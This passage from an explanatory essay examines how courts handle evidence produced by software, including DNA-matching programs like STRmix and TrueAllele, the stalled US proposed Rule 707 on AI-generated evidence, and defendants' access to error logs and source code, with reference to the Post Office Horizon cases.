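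By 10 March the discussion had moved to changing the Criminal Procedure Rules. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a peer complained that the presumption remained in place and asked for matching changes to the civil rules. Better disclosure procedures would help, but a defendant would still have to begin by casting doubt on a system that only the other side can inspect.

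The practical objection to abolishing the presumption is that prosecutors would have to prove the reliability of every routine program. In *Use of evidence generated by software* (2025), CILEX, a professional body for lawyers, expects the courts to settle quickly on what proof they need, which would ease the burden over time. That seems likely for common programs, because much of the same evidence could be reused in later cases.

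### DNA-matching software

A sample from a crime scene often contains DNA from several people. Programs such as STRmix, developed in New Zealand and Australia, and its American competitor TrueAllele estimate how strongly the mixture points to a suspect. They report a likelihood ratio:

Likelihood ratio = P(DNA results | suspect contributed) / P(DNA results | an unknown person contributed instead)

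A ratio of 1,000,000 means that the results are a million times as probable if the suspect contributed as they are if the suspect did not. If a coding error turned 100,000 into 1,000,000, neither the analyst nor the jury would notice anything wrong.

In 2015 Queensland authorities confirmed that a coding error in STRmix had affected the figures in 60 criminal cases. The developers have maintained that the effect was small. But each figure had looked valid, and the laboratory could identify the affected cases only after someone found the error.

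A program whose code works as designed can still be unreliable in a laboratory that hasn't tested it. In a New York murder case in 2016, TrueAllele gave no conclusive result, while STRmix linked the defendant, Oral Hillary, to DNA from the victim's fingernails. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not validated the program for its own use, and later acquitted Hillary.

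### Proposed Rule 707

Under Rule 702, US federal courts admit an expert's opinion only if it rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. If an expert relies on AI, the judge can examine the AI under that rule. But a party could avoid this examination by calling a witness who ran the AI but does not know how it works. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that Rule 707 would close this gap.

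Under the revised draft, a party offering AI output without an expert would have to prove that the output meets the standards of Rule 702. That would ordinarily still require an expert to explain the system, but in exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the draft's commentary, judges should consider what records the system keeps or deletes, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system. The rule would put the burden on whoever relies on the machine, whereas in England the accused has to raise a doubt about it.

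Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is a long way from taking effect. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible date more than three years away. The first version drew more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Many commentators found its term "machine-generated" too broad, while groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union argued that unexamined AI evidence was already a problem in criminal cases. On 7 May 2026 the committee revised the text but chose not to publish it for comment. Its parent committee took no action in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The advisory committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*.

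Even if adopted, the proposed rule will leave out much of the software discussed here. An expert usually presents DNA results, so Rule 702 already covers them. The revised draft applies only to AI, defined as systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. It would probably not cover ordinary accounting software like Horizon, although jurors can't see its faults either.

### Access to error logs and code

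Defendants have a strong claim to see a program's error logs, because the logs can contain a known fault that matches the facts of their case. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors in Horizon, and the Post Office resisted handing it over in the civil litigation. Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold a list of faults, because the list reveals little that a competitor could copy.

Source code is harder to obtain, but in a New York federal case in 2016, a judge ordered the city's laboratory to let the defence examine the code of its DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found a function that dropped some data from the calculation without making this clear to users. Validation studies had not revealed this, which is a strong argument for letting outsiders read the code.

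Developers oppose disclosing their code, arguing that it is their main asset and that reviewing it is impractical. In the New Jersey case *State v. Pickett*, the developer of TrueAllele said the program had about 170,000 lines, which would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. The appeal court still ordered access in 2021, with a protective order to keep the code confidential. An expert doesn't need to read every line, since a defence usually concerns a particular calculation.

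Disclosure should start with the evidence that is cheapest to produce. The prosecution should always hand over the error log, the software version and the validation results. If these raise a doubt, the defence should be able to run the program on samples with known answers. If testing can't settle the question, a judge should order a confidential code review. Defendants could share the cost. For a program used in 500 prosecutions, a $200,000 independent review would cost $400 a case.

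When defendants get access to error logs matters as much as how much access they get. Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty, often to false accounting so that the Post Office would drop a charge of theft. They never had a trial where a lawyer could question the software, so the error log would have helped them only if they had received it before pleading.
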